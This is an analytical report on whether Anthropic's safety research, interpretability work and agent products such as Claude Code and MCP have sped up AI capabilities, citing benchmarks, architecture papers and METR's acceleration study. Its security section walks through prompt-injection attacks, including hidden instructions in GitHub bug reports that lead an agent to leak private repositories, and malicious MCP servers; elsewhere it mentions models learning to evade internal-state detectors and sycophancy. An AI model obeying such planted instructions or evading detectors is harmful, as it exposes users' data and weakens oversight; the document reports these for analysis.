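| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
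| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding biased guesses | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

Scores on tests of moral knowledge rose with models' general ability, while scores on tests of behaviour often did not. More capable models knew more about ethics but were also more sycophantic. A company can't improve its sycophancy score by training a bigger model, so progress on that test is much better evidence of safety work. Ren's team warned against relying on the distinction between knowledge and behaviour without measuring each test's correlation with ability, and found that small changes to a test can greatly alter that correlation. It was 76.8% for BBQ's unambiguous questions and −37.3% for its ambiguous ones.

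The choice of formula can matter just as much. The team measured calibration in two ways on the same language models. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. The other measure, which only compares confidence with accuracy, had a 20.1% correlation.

Researchers disagree about what GPQA measures. Those who study the supervision of advanced AI use it as a safety test, while Huang's team used it to measure reasoning and counted a lower score as reasoning ability lost in making the model safer. Two papers could therefore report the same drop in opposite ways, as a loss of safety or as a side effect of improving it.

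A test that correlates highly with capability across different models can still be useful for comparing one model before and after training. On TruthfulQA, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at avoiding misconceptions before RLHF and much better afterwards, though its average exam score hardly changed. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's test of differential progress, added capability does not explain this gain in truthfulness. Ren and colleagues similarly consider the Brier score reasonable for comparing methods on a single model but misleading for comparing different models.

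### How a bonus makes mislabelling easier

An alignment bonus supports Anthropic's argument that safety can spread through competition. Ouyang's team wrote that developers might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax, which could leave highly capable systems unaligned. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum essay, gives RLHF as an example of the opposite, arguing that the leading laboratories adopted it because they needed it to compete, probably not because they feared a catastrophe. The essay adds that RLHF still made the models less toxic, but that it would probably not work for much more advanced systems.

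The same bonus makes it harder to check whether a company adopted a method for safety. If the method makes a product worse, outsiders can see that the company had some reason besides sales. But a safety team and a sales team would both choose a method that improves the product. Anthropic could then count better coding after RLHF as alignment progress, while a critic could count it as capabilities research.

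Companies can narrow this disagreement by publishing before-and-after results alongside those of a simple alternative. Anthropic did this for coding in 2022, and the gain from its safety training looked less impressive when compared with a simple prompt. Tests whose scores do not rise with general ability would also help. If training reduced sycophancy in a model whose exam scores stayed the same, a critic would find it hard to call that work capabilities research, even if customers also liked the result.

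## Whether interpretability research has made models more capable

RLHF and Constitutional AI change a model directly. Mechanistic interpretability, which Anthropic classes as alignment science, explains how a model works, so it affects capabilities only when someone uses the explanation.

Understanding how a model works could help engineers make models more capable in four ways. If they know which internal mechanisms are useful, they can design networks that learn them more easily. They can also choose better training data, as an Anthropic study suggested by linking repeated text to damaged copying mechanisms. They can adjust a model's internal signals while it runs, which researchers call steering. And they can find the cause of a fault sooner. The best evidence concerns network design, and most of it goes back to one discovery at Anthropic.

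### Induction heads

Almost all large language models are transformers, networks built around attention, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens as it processes the current one. Each attention layer contains several heads working in parallel. A head gives every token a key, which acts as a label, and a value, which is the information to pass on. It compares the current token with the keys of earlier tokens and collects the values of the best matches.

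*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a pair of attention heads that together continue a repeated pattern. For example, if each word is one token, they help a model predict "Dursley" after "Mrs Dursley smiled at Mrs".

1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now contains a record that "Mrs" came before.
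2. A head in a later layer, working at the second "Mrs", searches for a position that follows an earlier "Mrs". It finds "Dursley".
3. The later head copies "Dursley" forward and makes it more probable as the next token.

The later head is the induction head. It follows the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B], even for random tokens the model has never seen together.

Olsson's team proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They measured this ability as the difference in loss between the 50th token and the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means that a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads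 formed in the same period. In models with one layer, which cannot form induction heads, the difference never grew much.

To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the team made them easier to form. They replaced each token's key with a mixture of its own key and the previous token's:

*new kⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁*

The model learns *s*, which lies between 0 and 1. Because each key now includes information from the previous token, one layer can do what would otherwise take two. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and deeper models with it acquired in-context learning earlier. When the team removed induction heads from small trained models, those built only from attention layers lost almost all of their in-context learning.

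They had no results from removing induction heads in their largest models, and described the evidence for those models as correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later extended the causal evidence somewhat. After induction heads were removed, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance on artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

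Olsson's team gave two safety reasons for the study. In-context learning makes a model's behaviour harder to predict after a long text, and a sudden change during training might produce dangerous behaviour as abruptly as useful skills. But in-context learning also let GPT-3 perform new tasks from a few examples, so the team had identified a mechanism that any developer would want to strengthen.

### H3 and Hyena

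Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the comparisons. State space models avoid this by carrying a fixed-size memory forward from token to token. They needed less computation than transformers but were worse at language, and *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated why.

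"Hungry Hungry Hippos" used two artificial tasks that it said had been "proposed as a mechanistic basis for in-context learning in Transformers", citing Olsson's paper. In the induction task, a model must recall the token that followed a special marker. In the recall task, it reads pairs such as a–2, c–4 and b–3, then sees *a* again and must answer 2. Existing state space models did badly at both tasks, so the team designed a layer called H3 to handle them. One part of the layer remembers recent tokens and can detect that the previous one was *a*. A multiplication then lets the 2 through to a second part, which stores it for the rest of the text.

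The table gives accuracy on the two tasks for small two-layer models, and perplexity on web text for 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction task | Recall task | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
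| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces plus two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 plus two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, which is good evidence that the tasks revealed a real weakness. But the tasks were an imperfect guide, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both and better on real text. H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer, but so did Gated State Spaces with two attention layers, and H3's version was only 0.2 points better. Interpretability therefore deserves little credit for beating the transformer.

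Fu's team built hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. A version with 1.3 billion generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of the same size. The team also wrote FlashConv, a faster training algorithm based on knowledge of computer chips, not on induction heads. They took the recall task from a 2016 paper on memory in neural networks, not from Anthropic's work.

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalized H3 and credited interpretability more openly. They chose design tasks, including recall and induction, that were "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", citing Olsson's paper and an earlier one from Anthropic, among others. They used these tasks to identify properties of attention worth preserving, such as its ability to connect any two tokens, however far apart. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity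 with 20% less training computation. It ran twice as fast as highly optimized attention on texts of 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast on texts of 64,000.

### The path to large models

Later designs built on H3 and Hyena, though neither became a standard design for leading models. Tri Dao, who worked on both, later developed Mamba, a better-known state space model, with Albert Gu. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) wrote that they built on intuition from two artificial tasks, selective copying and induction heads, and again cited Olsson. Mamba can retain some information and discard the rest because its rule for processing each token depends on the token, whereas older state space models applied the same fixed rule to every token. The 3-billion-parameter version matched transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

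The next steps are less direct. Researchers combined a memory-fading mechanism from Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, with the delta rule, another method of updating memory, in a design called Gated DeltaNet. Zhang, Lin and colleagues at the Chinese company Moonshot AI refined that design into Kimi Delta Attention in *Kimi Linear* (2025). They used the same recipe to train a 48-billion-parameter hybrid and a full-attention model. The hybrid scored higher on every evaluation and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

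Moonshot AI then built a much larger model on Kimi Delta Attention, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model described in *Kimi K3* (2026). According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 layers use the design, as do 69 layers in K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026. He considers K3 a frontier-level model. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01, Nemotron-H and Qwen3.5 among the models from other companies that use related designs.

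A very large commercial model can therefore be traced back to Anthropic's work on induction heads, but Anthropic's contribution gets smaller at each step. Gu and Dao's other task was a variant of a copying test from 2016, and they connected their mechanism to gates that recurrent networks already used. Researchers had applied the delta rule to this kind of attention in 2021, the year before Olsson's paper. Zhang's team presents its work as an extension of Gated DeltaNet, and Raschka explains the same history without mentioning interpretability. The induction task helped researchers see what was missing from designs that use less compute, but most of the parts came from other work.

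H3, Kimi Linear and Inkling, a 2026 model from Thinking Machines Lab, all contain short convolutions, a small component that mixes each token's information with that of the few tokens before it. This resembles the first step of the induction mechanism. It is unclear how much these convolutions help large models. Raschka notes that Inkling's release includes no experiment isolating their effect. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that removing them from Gated DeltaNet did not change its findings about long texts, but it tested this only at small scale.

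### A transformer redesigned for induction

Researchers at the Chinese company Baichuan used the discovery more directly. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, set out to make induction heads easier for a transformer to learn. They mixed each token's key with the previous token's key, and did the same with the values:

*new kⱼ = α₁kⱼ + α₂kⱼ₋₁* and *new vⱼ = β₁vⱼ + β₂vⱼ₋₁*

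The first formula is nearly the same as the one Olsson's team had used as an experimental test. It adds hardly any computation, and the whole change adds only four learned parameters per head. Xu's team trained models with and without the change on the same data.

| Model | Training tokens | Average benchmark score, standard attention | Average benchmark score, modified attention |
|---|---|---|---|
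| 2.9 billion parameters | 500 billion | 36.45 | 38.57 |
| 19 billion parameters | 200 billion | 38.06 | 38.83 |

This is the clearest case of interpretability research raising capabilities, because the researchers said the mechanism motivated their change and they compared otherwise matching models. The gains are modest. Xu's team ran most of the experiments only once, though the modified version also had lower training loss in all five repeats with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Baichuan then used a similar operation in a commercial-scale medical model. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) states that the operation helps in-context learning and cites a 2024 paper by Xu, almost certainly this one.

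Xu and colleagues also said that many researchers had analysed induction heads but few had used the analysis to improve transformers. If such spillover were easy, more people should have managed it in the two and a half years since Olsson's paper. Xu and colleagues added that their change might make induction heads easier to locate, which would help interpretability in return.

### Features and steering

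Most of a model's knowledge is harder to read than a copying rule. Individual neurons usually respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts, because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each across many of them. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), describes how Anthropic and others separated these mixtures with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's internal state *h* as a sum of directions:

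*h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ*

Each direction *d* is a feature, which ideally stands for one concept, and the matching *f* is its strength. Training keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few features explain any one state. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts.

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of one direction to its internal state as it runs:

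*new h = h + a·d*

Anthropic demonstrated feature steering with Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model in which researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which showed that researchers could control the model's behaviour but made it a worse assistant. In a 2024 study of features related to social bias, Anthropic found that moderate steering left general test scores largely intact, while stronger steering reduced them. Steering some features also affected seemingly unrelated behaviour. Neither result suggests that amplifying a feature makes a model more capable.

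### Persona vectors and training on internal signals

Anthropic's 2025 research on persona vectors applied the same idea to character, which the company also shapes through character training. The researchers prompted a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to avoid it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average internal states in the two cases. They tested the method on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, mainly for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts.

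Subtracting the vector while a model ran reduced the unwanted trait but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, an academic exam. The researchers got better results by adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training put less pressure on the weights to encode it. This largely prevented the trait from growing and lowered MMLU scores little or not at all. The first method therefore had an alignment tax that the second nearly avoided, and neither clearly improved general ability.

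The researchers also used the vectors to screen training data. They measured how far each example would push a model along a vector, and flagged examples likely to produce a bad trait, including some that another language model had missed. A developer could use the same measurement to remove data that makes a model invent facts. Customers would value a more accurate model as much as safety researchers would, so the commercial spillover could be larger than the exam scores suggest.

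Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, has gone further by using internal signals as rewards. In early 2026 it reported training a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 with rewards from detectors that check the model's internal state for signs of invented facts. The trained model was 58% less likely to invent facts, and its scores on standard benchmarks held steady. Interpretability thus made the model more reliable, though the model is far smaller than the leading ones. Training against a detector also carries a safety risk, because the model may learn to avoid triggering it, making the detector less useful for finding hidden problems.

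### Commercial value

Amodei wrote in the 2025 essay that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially to create "a unique advantage", especially in industries that pay for explanations of decisions. He gave the example of mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions and so rules out opaque models. Being able to limit a model's errors could also open other high-stakes markets.

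He then told competitors to invest more in interpretability themselves if they did not want Anthropic to gain this advantage. This strategy applies the race to the top to one field of research, and it works only if interpretability makes money. The gain he describes is mostly that companies can use a model in more settings, which could bring in revenue to fund larger models without raising any test score.

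The essay also describes a debugging trial in which one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei hopes such methods will eventually work like a brain scan that reveals deception, power-seeking and a model's "cognitive strengths and weaknesses". Knowing those strengths and weaknesses would also be useful to a capabilities team. But the flaw in the trial was planted, and Amodei does not say how much time the tools saved.

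### The argument over publishing

H3 was a concrete example relevant to a dispute alignment researchers were already having online. In 2023, some of them argued that Anthropic and others should be more careful about publishing interpretability work. They reasoned that any discovery can serve either capabilities or alignment, but that capabilities are easier to improve and far more people work on them. Some wanted researchers to focus on narrower questions, such as how a model represents its values, because they thought general studies of how transformers work would mostly help people build better ones. Others proposed sharing sensitive findings only within a trusted network.

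Defenders of publication replied that developers already have many ways to improve capabilities, so one more adds little, while a single workable approach to alignment could matter enormously. They also thought secrecy would slow the growth of a young academic field. A common argument was that designs inspired by interpretability rarely remain useful at large scale, where adding computing power tends to work better than adding structure, and that H3 had contributed to no leading model.

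That last argument was fair in 2023 but is weaker now that Kimi K3 uses a distant descendant of the work. The argument about existing routes has held up better, since the designers of these models could also draw on older recall tests, gates and the delta rule. Publication probably sped up the search for efficient designs, but nothing in the record suggests the search depended on it.

Some participants favoured a rule of reviewing each paper before release, which would have been hard to apply to Olsson's paper. The paper did not report an improved product. Its most reusable engineering was the formula for mixing keys, and omitting that formula would have removed Anthropic's main experimental evidence that induction heads mattered in models of different depths.

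### The complaint that the field has produced too little

Sceptics worry instead that interpretability has done too little for either safety or capabilities to justify the attention it gets. Amodei conceded part of this in 2025, writing that discoveries about features and circuits did not by themselves show how to reduce risks. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that many findings remain "underutilized" in areas such as medical AI because nobody can certify them. They cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found both partly right, but the two papers' methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

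*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay hosted by Stanford University, argues in response that studies of attention have led to "numerous fundamental improvements". Its examples include attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a great deal of attention regardless of their meaning. The essay accepts that these analyses are often informal and unlike the structured work most people associate with the field, but still counts them as interpretability. Under that broad definition, the field has a better record of usefulness but also more capabilities spillover, much of it from researchers who never claimed to be working on safety.

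On the narrower definition, which fits most of Anthropic's work, interpretability's effects on capabilities and safety both look small so far. The measured capability gains are a couple of benchmark points at Baichuan and more efficient attention, to which interpretability contributed. For safety, researchers can find some planted flaws, flag some harmful training data and limit a few bad traits in small models. Amodei wants interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Success would shift the balance towards safety and also give Anthropic the commercial advantage he described.

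## Claude Code, the Model Context Protocol and the spread of AI agents

Anthropic's tools for agents have increased its revenue and sped up its own research much more than its interpretability work has. Three releases within about four months did much to shape today's agents. Computer use lets Claude operate a screen and keyboard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to outside tools and data, and Claude Code is a coding agent. Anthropic gave a developed safety argument only for computer use.

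### What Anthropic said at the releases

Anthropic released computer use to developers in public beta on 22 October 2024. A program sends Claude a screenshot, Claude replies with an action such as a click at certain coordinates, and the program performs the action and sends a new screenshot. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% using screenshots alone. The next-best system scored 7.8%, and people usually score 70 to 75%.

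In a post published with the release, Anthropic argued that it was safer to introduce computer control early, while models were still weak. It said later models might need much stricter safeguards, and that giving one of them control of a computer for the first time would be riskier. Starting early would let the company deal with problems while little was at stake. Amodei had used similar reasoning about GPT-3 at OpenAI. The argument is good, but it supports early testing more strongly than early sale, since Anthropic could have started with a small group of testers.

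Anthropic made progress on one of these problems, prompt injection, after the release. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that the model will obey them. In August 2025, Anthropic tested a version of Claude that works in a web browser and found that these attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defences and 11.2% with them. By November it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model under a different test, and said even this was a meaningful risk.

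Anthropic gave no comparable argument for MCP, which it published on 25 November 2024. It said the aim was to help models give better, more relevant answers by connecting them to the places where people keep their data. It released Claude Code as a research preview on 24 February 2025, saying it wanted to learn how developers use Claude for coding to improve future models. It also said its staff used the tool to build Claude.

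Claude Code and MCP are products and capabilities work by Anthropic's 2023 definitions, so the mislabelling charge barely applies to them. Safety research contributed to them indirectly. RLHF helped teach models to follow instructions, which an agent has to do over many steps, but training on programming tasks that a computer can check probably did more for coding.

### How a coding agent fixes a bug

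A language model only produces text. A coding agent is a model plus an ordinary program that carries out the instructions the model writes and gives it the results. Suppose an invoicing system crashes whenever someone enters an invoice dated 31 January.

1. The developer describes the crash. The program sends this description to the model, with a list of tools it may use, such as searching files, editing them and running commands.
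2. The model asks to search for the code that calculates due dates. The program runs the search and sends back the results.
3. The model asks to read the file it has found. The code adds one to the month and keeps the day, which produces 31 February.
4. The model writes a short test with an invoice dated 31 January and asks to run it. The test crashes in the same way, which confirms the cause.
5. The model edits the code to use the last day of the month when the date does not exist. Depending on the settings, the program may first ask the developer for permission.
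6. The model runs all the project's tests. A December invoice now fails because the new code looks for the length of month 13. The model reads the error, corrects the edit and runs the tests again.
7. When every test passes, the model describes the change and requests no more tools, which ends the loop. The developer reviews the result.

A chatbot could have suggested the first edit, but the developer would have had to find the file, paste in the code and discover the December error. The program that surrounds the model in a coding agent is fairly simple, and most of the agent's ability comes from the model. A competitor can therefore copy the agent's design quickly, but needs a strong model to make it work well.

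### How MCP saves work

Before a shared standard existed, a developer who wanted an AI application to read a company's calendar usually wrote a connector for that pair. Connecting 10 applications to 20 tools this way takes 10 × 20 = 200 connectors. If they all support the same standard, developers need only 10 + 20 = 30 pieces of software.

MCP defines three roles. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Code. A server is a program that provides access to a tool or data, such as a calendar. The host runs a separate client to handle the connection to each server.

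When the host connects, its client requests a list of the calendar server's functions. The list describes each function in plain language and gives the inputs it needs, such as a date. The host passes the list to the model. If a user asks about Tuesday's meetings, the model requests the right function and the client sends the request to the server, which looks up the meetings and returns them. The calendar's developers do not need to know which model the host uses.

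OpenAI said on 26 March 2025 that it would support MCP across its products, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said two weeks later that Gemini would support it too. Microsoft announced support in Windows in May. On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, which OpenAI and the payments company Block helped to found. The new body is part of the Linux Foundation, which looks after widely shared software. By then Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the main development kits, though automated systems make many such downloads.

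Anthropic's main competitors adopted MCP by name, which is unusually clear evidence of copying. They gained mostly convenience rather than a new ability, since OpenAI's models had been able to request outside functions since June 2023. MCP made each new tool available to all the companies' models at once, which raised the commercial value of every capable agent, including Anthropic's own.

### Rival agents

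| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The startup Cognition announces Devin, a coding agent |
| October 2024 | Anthropic releases computer use |
| December 2024 | Google shows Project Mariner, which operates a web browser, and Jules, a coding agent |
| January 2025 | OpenAI releases Operator, which also operates a web browser |
| 6 February 2025 | GitHub previews an agent mode for its coding assistant, Copilot |
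| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic previews Claude Code |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases Codex CLI |
| 25 June 2025 | Google releases Gemini CLI |

OpenAI and Google both released AI agents that could control a computer or browser soon after Anthropic did, but the order of release is weak evidence that they were responding to it. The Information had reported in February 2024 that OpenAI was developing software to take over a user's device. Coding agents also existed before Claude Code.

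There is a stronger case that OpenAI and Google imitated Claude Code with Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Like Claude Code, both tools run in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and both appeared within four months of it. But open-source programmers had already built coding assistants for the terminal, and neither company presented its tool as an answer to Anthropic's. Claude Code's success probably led rivals to give this kind of product more attention, but it is much less likely to have given them the idea of a coding agent.

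### Usage and revenue

Claude Code quickly became a large business. Anthropic put the product's run-rate revenue (a year's revenue at the current pace) at over $500 million in September 2025 and $1 billion in November. By February 2026 it was over $2.5 billion, roughly 18% of the company's total. That share understates the importance of coding to Anthropic, because other companies also pay to use Claude in their own coding products.

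Anthropic's revenue from all products reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Spending of $5 billion on short-term computing contracts turned the second quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million, and the company had committed to $895.4 billion of future spending on computing. Income from agents helps to pay for larger models even when competitors copy nothing from Anthropic.

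Coding agents have spread far beyond one company. GitHub, which stores much of the world's software, received about one billion code changes in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026. Some of these changes are trivial, but a roughly fourteenfold increase in the yearly rate is hard to explain without agents.

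### Security problems

MCP made prompt injection more dangerous because it gives a model more to read and more ways to act. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed how an agent using an MCP server for GitHub could be attacked. An attacker posts a bug report containing hidden instructions in a public project. When the project's owner asks an agent to look through the bug reports, the agent follows the instructions, reads the owner's private projects and publishes details from them. The attack can't be prevented by repairing a single faulty line of code, because every part of the system works as its designers intended.

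Servers can also be malicious. An attacker can put instructions in a server's descriptions of its functions, which the model reads. In September 2025, researchers at Koi Security found that an MCP server for sending email had begun copying every message to its developer after 15 harmless versions. The first version of the standard also lacked a common way for remote servers to check what a user may access. The standard's developers added one in March 2025.

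In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code and MCP to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Agents also help defenders. In the first weeks of an Anthropic security project, the company's Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities, faster than developers could repair them.

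The argument for releasing agents early depended on developers having time to solve problems such as prompt injection while agents were still weak. Developers have made some attacks less likely to succeed, but businesses adopted agents before anyone had a complete defence.

### Agents in Anthropic's own research

Favaro and Clark reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its main codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code's preview. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

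Anthropic cautioned that eight times the code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is Amdahl's law, which limits how far speeding up one part of a job can speed up the whole. If a task takes up a fraction *p* of the working time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

*overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]*

If coding takes half of an engineer's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed of the job. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

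Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used a similar limit to interpret the eightfold figure. If coding took half of engineers' time and other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most double the output of code. Since output rose eightfold, engineers must have also sped up their other work or begun to write much more code for each useful result. Both are likely, and a line count doesn't show how much each contributed.

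Staff surveys have a different weakness. In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than without any AI, and the median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it. METR (2026) wrote that the results of an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, citing the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

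Tests with fixed goals give firmer results, though on narrower tasks. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original program was, so Mythos Preview's result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times as fast.

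The models' judgement about what to try next has improved less clearly. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher using Claude Code had taken an unproductive direction, and asked various models to suggest a next step without showing them what came later. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. That comparison favours the models, since the researcher had gone wrong in every case. The judging copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well.

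Agents can speed up safety research too. Anthropic gave a group of them an open alignment problem, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The experiment supports the hope that agents will help with alignment, but the ability to propose experiments and run them against a score is equally useful for capabilities research.

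### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of how far AI has sped up the company's work. METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks between August and October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark results, computing power, staffing and AI use, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer during talks with Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

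METR saw unusually sensitive material, including results for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. It did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). In mid-October, near the end of the study, Anthropic agreed to give METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

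The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Measurement | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
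|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old pace, one year brings nearly two years of the earlier progress. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure with other developers' models: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than others. Results from unreleased models also affect the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress.

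METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. The models could not yet contribute very significantly on their own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that this might change. A speed-up of this size therefore does not require AI to replace researchers.

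Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published study, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was withholding confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This fits its old policy of not publishing capabilities research, and it limits spillover through copying. The redactions also mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the central question of why the team thinks AI caused the acceleration. METR had reason to avoid both publishing a wrong estimate, which would damage its reputation, and criticising the redactions, which might lose it future access.

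Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have given outsiders some of the missing evidence on whether the company speeds up safety research more than capabilities. Without it, the study shows that Anthropic is moving faster, but not how much of the extra speed goes into safety.

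The study also does not isolate the effect of Claude Code. Anthropic's staff used the tool before its public release and would presumably have kept using it if the company had never sold it. The release brought in revenue and encouraged competitors, but Anthropic's own research sped up mainly because of better models and their use inside the company.

### From a doubling to a tenfold speed-up

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she treats capability as the product of training computation and the efficiency of the methods. If *c* is the growth rate of computation and *a* that of efficiency, total progress is *c + a*. To double the total while *c* stays the same, efficiency must grow at

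*2(c + a) − c = 2a + c*

That is 2.5 to 3 times the old rate if *c* is between *a*/2 and *a*. Better methods come from both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that it would take four to nine times the labour, allowing for some uncertainty about the speed-up. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

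The agreement is suggestive, but the staff figure is also self-reported, and the model is sensitive to its assumptions. By the same arithmetic, the fourfold gain from the March survey would have made total progress about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. A developer could therefore quadruple its researchers' output without doubling its rate of progress.

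### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Whether the pace of progress has doubled matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for it. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing the work, not from extra computing power.

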